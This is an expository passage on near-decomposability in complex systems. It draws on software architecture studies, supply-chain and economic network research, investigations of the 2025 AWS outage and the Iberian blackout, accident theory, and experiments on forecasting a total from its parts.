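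MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used this measure, propagation cost, to compare two large programs. Linux is an operating system that volunteers developed over the internet, and Mozilla began as a commercial browser at the firm Netscape. In versions of similar size, propagation cost was about 17 per cent for Mozilla and 5 per cent for Linux. Netscape had just opened Mozilla's code to outside contributors. Later in 1998, Mozilla's developers redesigned the code to make it easier for those contributors to work on, and its propagation cost fell below 3 per cent, less than that of a comparable version of Linux.

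These figures count only function calls, in which one file runs code that belongs to another. *Hidden Structure*, a later survey by Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), also counted links between the classes that organise the code. On this broader count, 561 of early Mozilla's 1,684 files formed a single cyclic group and 448 others depended on it, so the propagation cost was at least 20 per cent. After the redesign, the group held 15 per cent of the files and a further 46 per cent depended on it, so the propagation cost was at least 9 per cent. The redesign made a large difference on either count, but the program is still much more connected on the broader one.

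### Large cores

The survey covered 1,286 releases of 17 programs. Baldwin and colleagues called the largest cyclic group in a program the Core. They classed a program as core-periphery if the Core held more than 6 per cent of the program's files and was at least one and a half times as large as the next cyclic group. Two thirds of the releases met this definition. Another 25 per cent were borderline, with 4 to 6 per cent of files in the Core, and only 7 per cent had no cyclic group above 4 per cent. The remaining six releases, all of the office suite Open Office, had several large cyclic groups of similar size.

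Core size varied widely, even among programs that do the same job. In the last surveyed releases of three operating systems, the core made up 7 per cent of the files in Linux (621 of 8,414), 17 per cent in Apple's Darwin and 26 per cent in Open Solaris. In some smaller programs it was nearly half.

The finding that "most programs have a large core" is weaker than it sounds. The researchers chose their threshold of 5 per cent, with a margin of one point either side, after looking at the same data. With a threshold of 10 per cent and a margin of two points, Linux and the browser Chrome would become borderline and three other programs would leave the borderline group. The median Core held 9 per cent of the files, so in half the releases more than nine tenths of the files were outside the Core. Baldwin and colleagues also stress that their sample was not random. Still, a Core of a few per cent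 can be a serious problem in a big program, since 5 per cent of 6,000 files is 300 files, each of which depends on all the others.

Programmers cannot easily see these groups. They keep files in nested folders, which look like one of Simon's hierarchies, but in one version of Linux the 118 Core files were spread over eight of the ten top-level folders. Counting direct links does not reveal the Core either. Early Mozilla and a large commercial program had similar scores on a standard measure of direct coupling, 5.39 and 4.86, but the Core held 33 per cent of Mozilla's files and 3.5 per cent of the commercial program's.

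Cores also do not reliably shrink as a program matures. When the researchers compared successive releases, the Core's share of the files fell steadily in three programs, stayed about the same in eight, rose in two and changed abruptly in four, including Linux and Mozilla. In the accounting program GnuCash, for example, the Core dropped from 70 files to 16 in a release that nearly doubled the program's size. The researchers knew from interviews that Mozilla's developers had intended the change, and the abrupt drops elsewhere look like deliberate redesigns too.

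### Are these programs nearly decomposable?

A large Core is strong evidence against full decomposability but weaker evidence against near-decomposability, because propagation cost is calculated as if every link always passed a change on. If 100 files form a ring, each dependent on the next, they are all in one cyclic group and the propagation cost is 100 per cent. But if a change to one file forces a change in the file that depends on it only one time in ten, a revision affects about 0.11 other files on average. If it does so nine times in ten, the average is about nine. The design structure matrix is the same in both cases, but the ring is close to Simon's description only in the first.

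Telling these cases apart would require measuring how often a change to one file forces a change in another, for example from the record of past revisions. Evidence on productivity and defects is a partial substitute. Sturtevant (2013), in *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, studied eight versions of a product at one software firm. He estimated that differences in architectural complexity could account for a halving of programmers' productivity and a tripling of the number of defects per line of code. We would not expect such large differences if the links in complex regions seldom mattered. But task difficulty may explain some of the effect, since the hardest tasks may need both the most complex code and the most corrections.

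Simon expected weak links between parts to be normal in complex systems, but in software, keeping them weak seems to take continuing effort. A programmer who adds a link gets a working feature that day, but the loop it closes makes more work for whoever changes the code later. The evolved networks similarly lost their modules when selection favoured only performance. Unlike evolution, engineers can compute the Core and deliberately remove it, as Mozilla's developers largely did.

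### Do products copy the organisations that make them?

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway proposed that the systems an organisation designs copy its patterns of communication. Management researchers call this the mirroring hypothesis. It predicts that people will let their components depend on one another if they talk constantly, but will agree on an interface and keep to it if they rarely talk.

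Organisations seem to divide roughly as Simon said, with departmental boundaries acting much like the walls in his building. Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman (2008), in *Communication (and Coordination?) in a Modern, Complex Organization*, analysed millions of emails and meetings among thousands of employees of one large firm. Whether two people communicated depended heavily on whether they belonged to the same unit and worked in the same place, and much less on similarities such as sex or length of service. This is good evidence about who talks to whom, but counting messages may understate the coupling between departments, because a single message can carry a decision that changes everyone's work.

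MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, tested mirroring by pairing programs of similar size and purpose. One program in each pair came from an open-source project, whose contributors are scattered and loosely organised, and the other from a commercial firm. The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every pair, by up to a factor of eight. Baldwin and colleagues compared the Cores of five such pairs:

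| Type of program | Core in the open-source program | Core in the commercial program |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 3.4% | 69.6% |
| Word processor | 6.1% | 46.1% |
| Spreadsheet | 25.8% | 57.3% |
| Operating system | 6.3% | 28.0% |
| Database | 7.7% | 48.8% |

If the type of organisation made no difference, the open-source program would have the smaller Core in all five pairs about 3 per cent of the time. It is less certain that the organisation shapes the code, because volunteers may only join projects whose code they can work on in pieces. Mozilla is some evidence that it does, since the same program became more modular after its organisation changed. But its developers changed the structure deliberately, so the case shows that a looser organisation needed a looser design, not that such a design would have appeared without deliberate work.

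The widest review of the evidence is Colfer and Baldwin's *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2016), which covers 142 empirical studies. An earlier version, from 2010, found support for the hypothesis in 69 per cent of 102 studies. In the 2016 review, mirroring was common in studies of single firms and of whole industries, but open collaborative projects often departed from it. Contributors to these projects often work on closely interdependent parts even though they have different employers and may never have met. They can do this because they can all see the current state of the code and test their changes against it. This is compatible with the finding from the matched pairs that open-source programs have smaller Cores, since those Cores still need work and scattered volunteers are evidently able to do it.

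Colfer and Baldwin also describe firms whose structure only partly mirrors their product's. A manufacturer may buy a component from a supplier but keep engineers who understand it, so it can respond when a change in that component affects the rest of the product. With complete mirroring, every team corresponds to one part of the current product, and the risk is that no team is responsible for noticing that a different division would be better. This risk resembles the problem with the badly divided search for the plug, socket, nut and bolt.

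### Economies and their hubs

Simon claimed that an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other, shows an economy to be nearly decomposable apart from consumption. Many economists long held a related view, that shocks to single industries could not move a whole economy because good and bad shocks would average out in a large one.

If n equal sectors have independent shocks, each with a standard deviation of σ, the average shock has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With 400 sectors and a σ of 10 per cent, the average shock has a standard deviation of only 0.5 per cent. On this reasoning, recessions must come from something that affects most sectors together, such as a rise in interest rates.

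*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) showed that the conclusion depends on which sectors supply which others. In the paper's model, each sector makes its product from labour and other sectors' products, so a shock to one sector's productivity changes its customers' production costs. The table below shows the model's results for 400 sectors, each with half its costs in labour and half in purchased inputs. The shocks have a standard deviation of 10 per cent.

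| Pattern of supply | Variation in total output |
|---|---|
| Sectors buy nothing from one another | 0.5% |
| Every sector buys equally from all sectors | 0.5% |
| One sector supplies all the others | 5.0% |
| Twenty separate groups of 20, each with its own supplier | 1.2% |

When one sector is the only supplier, a 10 per cent shock to it changes every customer's output by about 5 per cent, however many customers there are. Unlike shocks to the customers, a shock to the supplier does not average out.

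The most decomposable economy and the most interconnected one have the same volatility. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded more generally that volatility depends on how unequal the sectors are as suppliers, not on the number of links in the input-output table. The economist Michael Horvath had earlier conjectured that fluctuations depend on how sparse the table is. For Simon's theory, this means that an economy whose table has few large entries can still be fragile if most of those entries are in the same few columns.

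Separate groups reduce variation when there are hubs. Together, twenty groups vary by 1.2 per cent when each has its own supplier, compared with 5 per cent when they all share one. The benefit disappears if the twenty suppliers all depend on the same power station, so links further up the chain matter as well as direct ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues then examined the 1997 input-output table of the United States, which covered 474 industries. A few industries supplied a disproportionate share of inputs, and the inequality was greater when the researchers also counted how important each supplier's customers were as suppliers. They estimated that volatility falls more slowly than 1/n^0.15 as the number of sectors, n, grows. On that estimate, going from 100 sectors to 400 would reduce volatility by less than a fifth, compared with a half under the simple averaging argument.

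That estimate extends the pattern of one country's table to economies with many more sectors. The model fixes the share of each sector's spending that goes to each supplier and assumes that shocks to different sectors are independent. Even so, it shows that having many sectors is not enough for the averaging argument to hold. *The Network Origins of Large Economic Downturns*, by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, found that supply links can also make deep recessions much more likely, even if very large shocks to individual sectors are rare.

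In November 2008, Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, asked the Senate to support General Motors and Chrysler, Ford's main rivals. The three firms competed for customers but bought from many of the same suppliers. Mulally argued that if either rival collapsed, those suppliers might fail and stop Ford's production within days, if not hours. A table of sales between the three carmakers would show almost no coupling, because they were linked through their suppliers. The American table suggests that major suppliers need the same exception that Simon made for consumption.

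### An earthquake as an experiment

How far a disturbance spreads is hard to measure from ordinary trade data, because many things change at once. The earthquake and tsunami that hit north-eastern Japan in March 2011 came closer to an experiment. The four worst-affected prefectures produced less than 5 per cent of Japan's output, and the earthquake was unrelated to how well firms elsewhere were run.

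In *Supply Chain Disruptions: Evidence from the Great East Japan Earthquake*, Carvalho, Nirei, Saito and Tahbaz-Salehi (2021) used records of which Japanese firms bought from which to study firms outside the disaster area. Firms with suppliers in the area had slower sales growth in the following year than firms with no such close links, and so did firms with customers there. The effect also reached firms that had no direct dealings with the area but traded with firms that did. Using a model of the whole supply network, they estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth in the year after it by 0.47 percentage points.

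The comparisons between firms are more reliable than the national figure, which also depends on the model's assumptions about how easily firms can replace a missing input. A factory can replace a supplier of standard screws within days, but it may have to stop production if it loses the only maker of a custom chip. Two firms with equal entries in an input-output table may therefore be coupled very differently to their suppliers.

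The damage weakened as it passed along the supply chains, as Simon's theory predicts if links between regions are weaker than links within them. But it crossed regional boundaries within a year, so a one-year forecast for a firm in Osaka would have been wrong if it ignored the firm's suppliers in the north-east. The study does not report how quickly each region settles internally, so we cannot tell from it whether Japan's regions were nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

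## Failures that spread between supposedly separate parts

After Japan's earthquake, losses passed along supply chains and slowed firms' growth over the following year. Other failures spread between supposedly separate parts within hours or seconds, and investigators have shown what linked the parts in a few cases. The parts may share a dependency that designers overlooked, protective devices may set one another off, or links that are weak in calm conditions may become strong under stress.

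### Three copies and one address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres called Regions. Each Region has several Availability Zones, which AWS keeps separate so that a fault in one should not spread to the others. Late on 19 October 2025, a database service called DynamoDB failed in the northern Virginia Region, and many other services failed with it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to DynamoDB's entry in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses.

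AWS had split the job of updating this entry between two independent components. A Planner decides which machines should receive traffic, and an Enactor writes that plan into the address book. Three Enactors run independently in three zones, so the job continues if one is lost, but all three write to the same entry. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was new, but before it wrote the plan, another Enactor installed a much newer one. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the other Enactor deleted as out of date. This left the entry empty, and the automatic system could not repair it. Both Enactors were running, and a single Enactor could not have caused this fault.

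From 11.48 p.m. Pacific time, no system could open a new connection to DynamoDB through that address. Engineers restored the entry at 2.25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2.20 p.m., so about four fifths of it came after they repaired the original fault. The service that launches rented servers has to keep renewing a lease on each physical machine, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB came back there were so many to renew that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. This closely resembled the congestion that Courtois found in computers past a critical load.

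Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4.14 a.m. they began limiting new requests and restarting machines to clear the queues. By 5.28 a.m. new servers were launching again, but their network settings arrived late. Automatic health checks therefore failed on some working equipment and took it out of service, until engineers switched off automatic removal at 9.36 a.m.

Some boundaries held, so servers that were already running were unaffected, and customers with copies of their tables in other Regions could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, customers of the data service Redshift in every Region could not use a common type of login, because Redshift called an interface in Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another Region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because its designers had prepared for an account system to stop responding, not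 for it to return invalid data. Outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

AWS already knew that other services relied on the database, since its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure in September 2015 that also spread to them. But engineers had missed how two Enactors could interfere with each other and how hard it would be to restart everything at once. A correct diagram of which service depends on which would not have shown either problem.

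### Safety switches that set one another off

At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. A panel of 49 experts found no single cause, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The collapse itself was a chain of generators disconnecting because the voltage was too high.

A generator's protective switch disconnects it at high voltage to prevent damage. The switch's setting can affect other plants, even though it seems to concern only the owner and the equipment. Many of these plants were also holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rose for the plants that remained.

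| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | Protective devices cut the alternating-current lines to France |
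| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the Iberian grid collapses |

The sequence took 27 seconds, which was too fast for control-room staff to respond. Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators switched it by hand, and only about 58 per cent of the equipment's capacity was connected at 12.32.

Small differences in settings can decide whether such a chain starts. Suppose the voltage is 430 kilovolts and each disconnection raises it by one. Ten plants have switches set to disconnect them at 431, 432 and so on up to 440. If some other plant disconnects, the voltage reaches 431 and the first of the ten disconnects, which raises the voltage to 432 and disconnects the second, and so on through all ten. If the lowest setting is 432 instead of 431, none of the ten disconnects. The coupling between plants is the same in both cases, so an engineer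 could not predict the outcome from the coupling alone. The mathematical results on near-decomposability assume that effects are proportional to their causes, so they do not cover such thresholds.

Spain's rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts but required some plants to stay connected only up to that same level, which left little margin. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) adds that some owners had set their switches to disconnect plants below the required limits, or without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief spike.

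Both countries' emergency plans worked as designed but did not stop the cascade. They respond to falling frequency, a sign of too little generation, by disconnecting customers. Disconnecting customers does not correct high voltage and can make it worse, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but adding heavy rotating machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

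### Links that strengthen under stress

Before 2007, banks and their regulators thought spreading risk made banking safer. A bank could sell its loans in bundles or buy credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's head of financial stability, Haldane (2009) argued that these strategies made sense for each firm but made the financial system fragile. The chains of claims between firms grew longer and harder to trace. Firms also became more alike as they moved into the same profitable businesses and managed risk in the same ways.

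Losses on American mortgages built up for more than a year before the worst of the financial crisis, but panic spread within days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Other firms believed Lehman was party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps. Net payouts on those contracts came to only about $5 billion, but nobody knew this in time. Banks that could not tell which others were about to lose money held on to their cash, and firms with no direct dealings with Lehman could not borrow. Central bank lending, government guarantees and government capital eventually halted the panic. For example, the US Treasury offered to guarantee money-market funds three days after one that held Lehman debt reported losses.

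Forced sales can link banks that have never lent to each other. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 8, whose lenders let it hold assets of up to 20 times its capital, can lose about 3 without having to sell anything. Each further loss of 1 forces it to sell assets worth 19 to get back within the limit. If the sales depress prices, every other bank with the same assets makes a loss, and some of them will have to sell too. Measurements taken in a calm year, when no bank has to sell, would have shown no coupling between these banks.

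Haldane described financial networks as "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that connections absorb small shocks but spread large ones. He therefore considered the calm decade before 2007 poor evidence of stability. In 2011 he developed the argument with Robert May, whose formula for the stability of ecological communities had shown that complexity can make a system fragile. They used deliberately simple models of banks to argue that regulators should look at the whole network, require the largest and best-connected banks to hold more capital, and value diversity and modular structure.

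According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, the physicist Neil Johnson replied that such toy models need rigorous statistical testing before anyone bases policy on them, while the economist Thomas Lux thought it essential to use what was known about networks. Johnson's objection is strong against using the models to set a capital requirement, because that needs measured numbers. It is weaker against the claim that separately safe banks can be unsafe together, because that claim requires only that the mechanism is possible and that something like it happened in 2008.

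### Boundaries that held

The Iberian blackout largely stopped at the Pyrenees. France lost about 7 megawatts of demand and one nuclear plant shut down, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025). Automatic disconnection spread the failure inside Spain because losing a plant made conditions worse for the others. It also contained the failure at the border, because cutting the lines to France prevented Iberia from pulling the French grid out of step.

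Québec's main grid kept running during the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected an area with about 50 million people. The official *Interim Report* (2003) lists eight American states and Ontario as affected, and Québec borders several of them. Its grid is permanently unsynchronised with its neighbours' grids and exchanges power with them mainly through direct-current links. On an alternating-current line, the flow of power depends on how far one grid's cycle lags behind the other's, so a grid that falls behind automatically draws power from its neighbour. A direct-current link carries the amount its controls are set to, so the power swings that tripped lines in Ontario and New York did not pass into Québec.

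The protection may not have covered every customer. The Library of Parliament's *The August 2003 Blackout*, a Canadian briefing, lists parts of Québec among the places that lost power. The boundary also doesn't help against trouble that starts inside it. In March 1989 a magnetic storm caused by the sun brought down Québec's grid in about a minute and a half and left some six million people without electricity for hours.

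Separating power grids stops failures from spreading between them, but it also prevents the grids from automatically supporting each other. That support has limits, though. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that doubling the connecting capacity would not have prevented the Iberian blackout, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage* (2025).

### Are such accidents normal?

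The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. He classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are complex if parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, and linear if they follow a familiar sequence. Coupling is tight if processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, whereas coupling in Simon's sense refers only to the strength of interactions.

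| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power stations |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities |

Perrow thought complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires immediate obedience to a central plan. He thought an organisation running a nuclear power station needs both but cannot have both. More safety equipment may not help, because it adds interactions. The half hour before the Iberian blackout fits this well, because operators damped swings in the grid by reducing exports and connecting more lines, and both measures raised the voltage.

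Perrow's theory is hard to test because analysts may not agree on how to classify a system until it fails. Perrow classed power grids, like dams, as systems with mostly linear interactions. If an unexpected blackout is enough reason to reclassify grids as systems with complex interactions, no accident can count against the theory.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations instead studied dangerous work that rarely goes wrong. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described American aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a crowded deck even though new recruits keep replacing experienced sailors. The crew follows rank in quiet periods, but when flying is intense, authority passes to whoever has the relevant experience. Several people then watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can stop one. If they are right, an organisation can switch between central and local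 control, which removes Perrow's dilemma.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had exploded by accident, but he found many near misses, some of which involved safety systems. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that the history supported Perrow's theory more, because the long run without disaster had depended partly on luck.

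Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, objected to both sides. With Karen Marais and Nicolas Dulac, she pointed out in 2004 that air traffic controllers keep planes well apart and that an aircraft carrier can suspend flying. Much of the successful organisations' record may therefore come from slack. If so, their methods may not work in systems without it.

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system and that reliable components do not guarantee it. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as touchdown, so it shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications. She concludes that engineers should start from the conditions the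 whole system must maintain, such as a safe voltage, and check that something controls each one at all times.

Spain's emergency plans support her argument, since they met every requirement and still controlled the wrong variable. But some switches in Spain did not comply with the rules, and the Enactors contained an ordinary programming error, so checking components would have removed part of the danger. Her argument is compatible with Simon's theory, since inspecting the rooms of his building one at a time leaves out the weak links between them.

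### What case reports leave out

Investigators choose these cases because something went badly wrong. AWS commits to a public report only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers, and ENTSO-E's expert panels investigate only major incidents. The reports therefore don't show how often boundaries fail. Suppose ten published reports each describe a fault that crossed a boundary. If the same boundaries contained ten other faults, they failed half the time, but if they contained 9,990, they failed once in a thousand. The ten reports would be the same in either case. Public reports of AI incidents also don't show how many faults were contained.

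Knowing the outcome also makes every contributing factor look decisive. Wind and solar output on the morning of the blackout followed the usual pattern for spring, and Spain had run its grid under the same voltage rules on many days without a collapse. The panel found that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. This is good evidence that the mechanism is not unique to Spain, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

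The panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator in normal operation, including those with no further consequences. This would help supply the missing figures, because an engineer could use a count of these disconnections to estimate how often one causes another, and whether that becomes more frequent as the voltage nears its limit.

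## Experiments on forecasting a whole from its parts

An engineer needs records of individual power plants to estimate how often one plant's disconnection causes another, but not to forecast next winter's total electricity demand. Simon (1990) argued in *Prediction and Prescription in Systems Modeling* that modellers should decide what a model is for before they build it, because the world is far more complex than anything a computer can simulate. He advised them to ask how much detail about timing they need and how much their data can support, whether they need to know the path a system takes or only where it settles, and whether they can simplify it by treating subsystems as aggregates.

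Forecasting the temperature of every cubicle in the two-room building requires four readings and the strength of every link, while the two-room model requires only two averages and one leakage rate. Forecasting the temperature at which the building will settle requires only the average of the four readings.

This works because we know exactly how heat moves through the building. Forecasters often have only a rough idea of each part, and then splitting a problem may add more error than it removes. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have tested when splitting helps.

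### Multiplying rough guesses

People may estimate an unfamiliar quantity, such as the number of packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, more accurately if they estimate several simpler quantities and multiply them. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people either to answer such questions directly or to estimate the parts first. Those who estimated the parts gave more accurate answers, especially to questions people knew little about. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic found a similar benefit in 1988 with 16 problems, such as estimating the value of cars imported into the United States.

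MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed both studies using the error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A ratio of 3 means the estimate was either three times the true value or a third of it. Six of the 1988 problems had answers of more than seven digits, and direct guesses on them varied widely. The typical ratio on these six was 99.3 for direct guesses and 3.0 for estimates built from parts. On five problems with smaller answers and closer agreement among direct guesses, splitting the problem raised the typical ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

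They then recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and assigned them at random to one method or the other on ten new problems:

| Problem | True answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
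| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

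MacGregor and Armstrong described the gain on the six large-number problems as roughly twenty-fold, a figure they got by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The benefit is real but much less consistent across problems than "twenty-fold" suggests, and only the results for area, accidents and wheat are statistically clear.

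The immigration problem shows how splitting can go wrong. Each part was as uncertain as the answer, so multiplying the parts could only widen the spread of the final estimates. The researchers had expected people to know one of the parts, the population of the United States, but the typical estimate was off by a factor of two.

Splitting also did little to make answers more precise. About 11 per cent of direct answers and 9 per cent of split ones came within 10 per cent of the true value. The method mainly prevents very large errors, which are common with large numbers because people struggle to judge their size. For example, the 1975 paper misprinted one true answer as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other researchers repeated the figure without noticing the mistake.

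MacGregor later reviewed the evidence in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001). Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) report in *Forecasting Principles* that his review covered 15 tests from three studies, and that splitting a problem into parts reduced error by 42 per cent when uncertainty was high. He recommended splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

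### How errors combine

Suppose a forecaster multiplies five estimates, each typically off by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so if the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of 1.5 raised to the power √5, or about 2.5. If all five errors are in the same direction, none cancel and the product is off by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

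Between these extremes, the power is √(5 + 20r), where r is the correlation between any two of the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. A direct guess that is typically off by a factor of three is more accurate than the split estimate once r exceeds about 0.12, a very weak correlation. But a direct guess that is typically off by a factor of ten is less accurate than the split estimate even if r is 1. So splitting helps most when the direct guess is very uncertain.

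Errors become correlated when several factors rely on the same mistaken fact or the same general optimism. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to devise their own ways to split a problem into parts. The trainees learned to do this well, but misinformation about a single fact could still badly bias the result. The same arithmetic applies to estimates of AI risk that multiply a chain of probabilities.

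As one remedy, MacGregor's review recommends splitting the problem in several ways and combining the answers. Green and colleagues cite an analysis of 30 studies in which combined forecasts had 12 per cent less error than the individual forecasts had on average. Combining helps less if every split uses the same wrong population figure.

### Coupled parts and correlated errors

The error in a forecast of a total depends on how far the errors in the forecasts of its parts add up or cancel out. Coupling describes how the parts affect each other, so its strength alone doesn't show whether they can safely be forecast separately.

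Two ice-cream kiosks on one beach may be strongly coupled, since any customer one gains is a customer the other loses. A forecaster could misjudge each kiosk's sales badly and still get the total right. Two kiosks on distant beaches may have no effect on each other, but if a forecaster wrongly expects sunshine along the whole coast, both forecasts will be too high and the errors will add up.

The error from ignoring a link depends on what the link does. In the two-room building, separate forecasts keep room A at 30 degrees and room B at 10. After 35 hours, each is wrong by about 5 degrees, but the forecast for the building's average is exactly right because the heat that leaves A enters B. For the earlier pair of subsystems that feed each other's disturbances, the separate forecasts and their sum are all too low by a factor of about seven after 100 months.

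A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the parts mainly pass something to one another or amplify one another. Near-decomposability somewhat limits the error from forecasting the parts separately in the short run, when weak links have had little time to act, but it doesn't reduce the error from a mistaken assumption shared by every part of the forecast.

### When a total is easier to forecast

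Economists have long debated whether to forecast a total directly or add up forecasts of its parts. Most expected adding up to work better, because the parts contain more information. Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches challenged this view in *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960). According to *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009), they found two cases in which an equation for the total explained more than the equations for the parts.

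Some of this is simple averaging. If the weather accounts for a tenth of the variance in daily sales at each of 100 kiosks, and independent luck accounts for the rest, then luck mostly cancels in the total and the weather accounts for 92 per cent of the variance in total sales. Adding up 100 correct weather-based forecasts gives the same answer as forecasting the total directly, so this effect is no reason to prefer the direct forecast.

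The direct forecast does better if the equations for the parts are wrong. Suppose each kiosk sells two more ice creams for every extra degree, but its thermometer's errors vary as much as the temperature does. An analyst who studies one kiosk at a time will estimate only one extra ice cream per degree, because half the variation in the readings is noise. On a day that is five degrees warmer than usual, the forecasts for the 100 kiosks add up to 500 extra sales, when the true figure is 1,000. An analyst who compares total sales with the average of all the thermometers will predict about 990, since the errors nearly cancel in the average. Aigner and Goldfeld suggested in 1974 that better measurement of totals might explain results like those of Grunfeld and Griliches.

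Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, preferred another explanation. He studied how much American manufacturers spent on research relative to their output. Past growth explained hardly any of the differences among firms in the same industry, but it explained 99 per cent of the differences between industries, where its estimated effect was more than 20 times as large. Pakes argued that the equations leave out something that firms in an industry share, such as common prospects, and that tends to go with the industry's past growth. The 99 per cent is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from averages for only four industries. But his explanation shows how an equation for totals can predict well and still mislead, since a single firm that grew faster than its rivals would not change its industry's prospects.

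An aggregate also becomes less reliable if a few members dominate it. Welsch and Kuh (1974) showed in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data* that estimates from totals can improve as a group grows, provided its members' circumstances change together and none makes up a large share of the total. Firms vary greatly in size, which limits the improvement, much as dominant suppliers keep shocks from averaging out.

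Later tests have had mixed results. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) compared a single equation for total employment with separate equations for 40 British industries. The single equation was marginally better within manufacturing, but the separate equations were much better for the economy as a whole. This fits the idea that splitting helps when the parts respond differently. For instance, business travellers and holidaymakers react differently to air fares, so an airline may do better to forecast them separately. This kind of splitting improved accuracy in all three comparisons reported by Green and colleagues.

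Forecasters can also use data about the parts without forecasting each part. *Combining disaggregate forecasts or combining disaggregate information to forecast an aggregate*, by Hendry and Hubrich, proposes putting these data directly into a model of the total. A model of inflation might include recent energy and food prices. They found that a sudden change in how the economy works makes forecasts worse but does not change which method is more accurate, so forecasting the parts separately does not protect against a sudden change in the couplings. The methods' relative accuracy depends on how well their equations fit the real relationships and how precisely those equations can be estimated from the data.

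### Making the forecasts add up

Many organisations need forecasts at every level. A retailer orders stock by product and shop but plans its finances on total sales, and separate forecasts of these rarely agree. Reconciliation adjusts all of them until they add up. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) describes minimum trace reconciliation, which Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman introduced in 2019, as the current state of the art. Its formula is:

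ỹ = S(SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹ŷ

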